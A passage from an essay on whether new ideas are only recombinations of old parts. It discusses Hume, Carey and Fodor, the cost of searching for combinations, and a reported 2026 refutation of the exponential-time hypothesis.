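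How quickly experts can restate a discovery gives some idea of how far it is from the concepts they already had. In late October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two researchers had already written simpler versions of the proof when Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) appeared a few days later. This suggests that experts could express the central idea in existing terms, although people can also learn new concepts quickly.

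### Parts small enough to build anything

The observation about Lean raises a problem for Hume, because almost anything counts as a recombination if the parts are small enough. Ord points out that someone could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, though the theory goes well beyond the book's ideas. Every new chess strategy is a sequence of legal moves. Every black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels, including those nobody will ever draw, is one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to fill in the pixels. The claim that artists can only recombine pixels is therefore uninformative about them, since it rules out no picture.

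The limit claim has content only if its defender names the parts and operations in advance and says what they can't produce. Hume did this when he claimed that a person born blind has no idea of colours. Carey lists the resources toddlers have and claims that those resources can't express the concept "exactly seven". The formula for image generators that assembles pictures from patches also has a definite limit, since it can never produce a shade missing from its training pictures. Any of these claims could turn out to be false. If a defender meets each counterexample by dividing the parts further, the claim becomes safe from refutation but uninformative.

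A more useful question is how hard a combination is to find. In the program induction examples, each added part made a rule ten times less probable. At that rate, a learner who guesses at random would need about 10²⁰ tries to find a particular combination of 20 parts, which is too many for a person or a computer. Suppose a second learner can find five parts at a time, recognise that the result is useful and keep it as a single part for the next stage. Each stage then takes about 100,000 tries, and all four take about 400,000. Both learners could build the final combination from the same primitives, but only the second will find it in practice.

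This is why it matters that people can reuse learned concepts and fuse shapes with practice, even if neither adds a primitive in Fodor's sense. The saving depends on recognising which unfinished results are worth keeping, which can be difficult. A mathematician can use a proof checker to confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not to find out whether it will help. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off between novelty and usefulness in the combinations that small language models produce, and suggested that it may affect creative systems in general.
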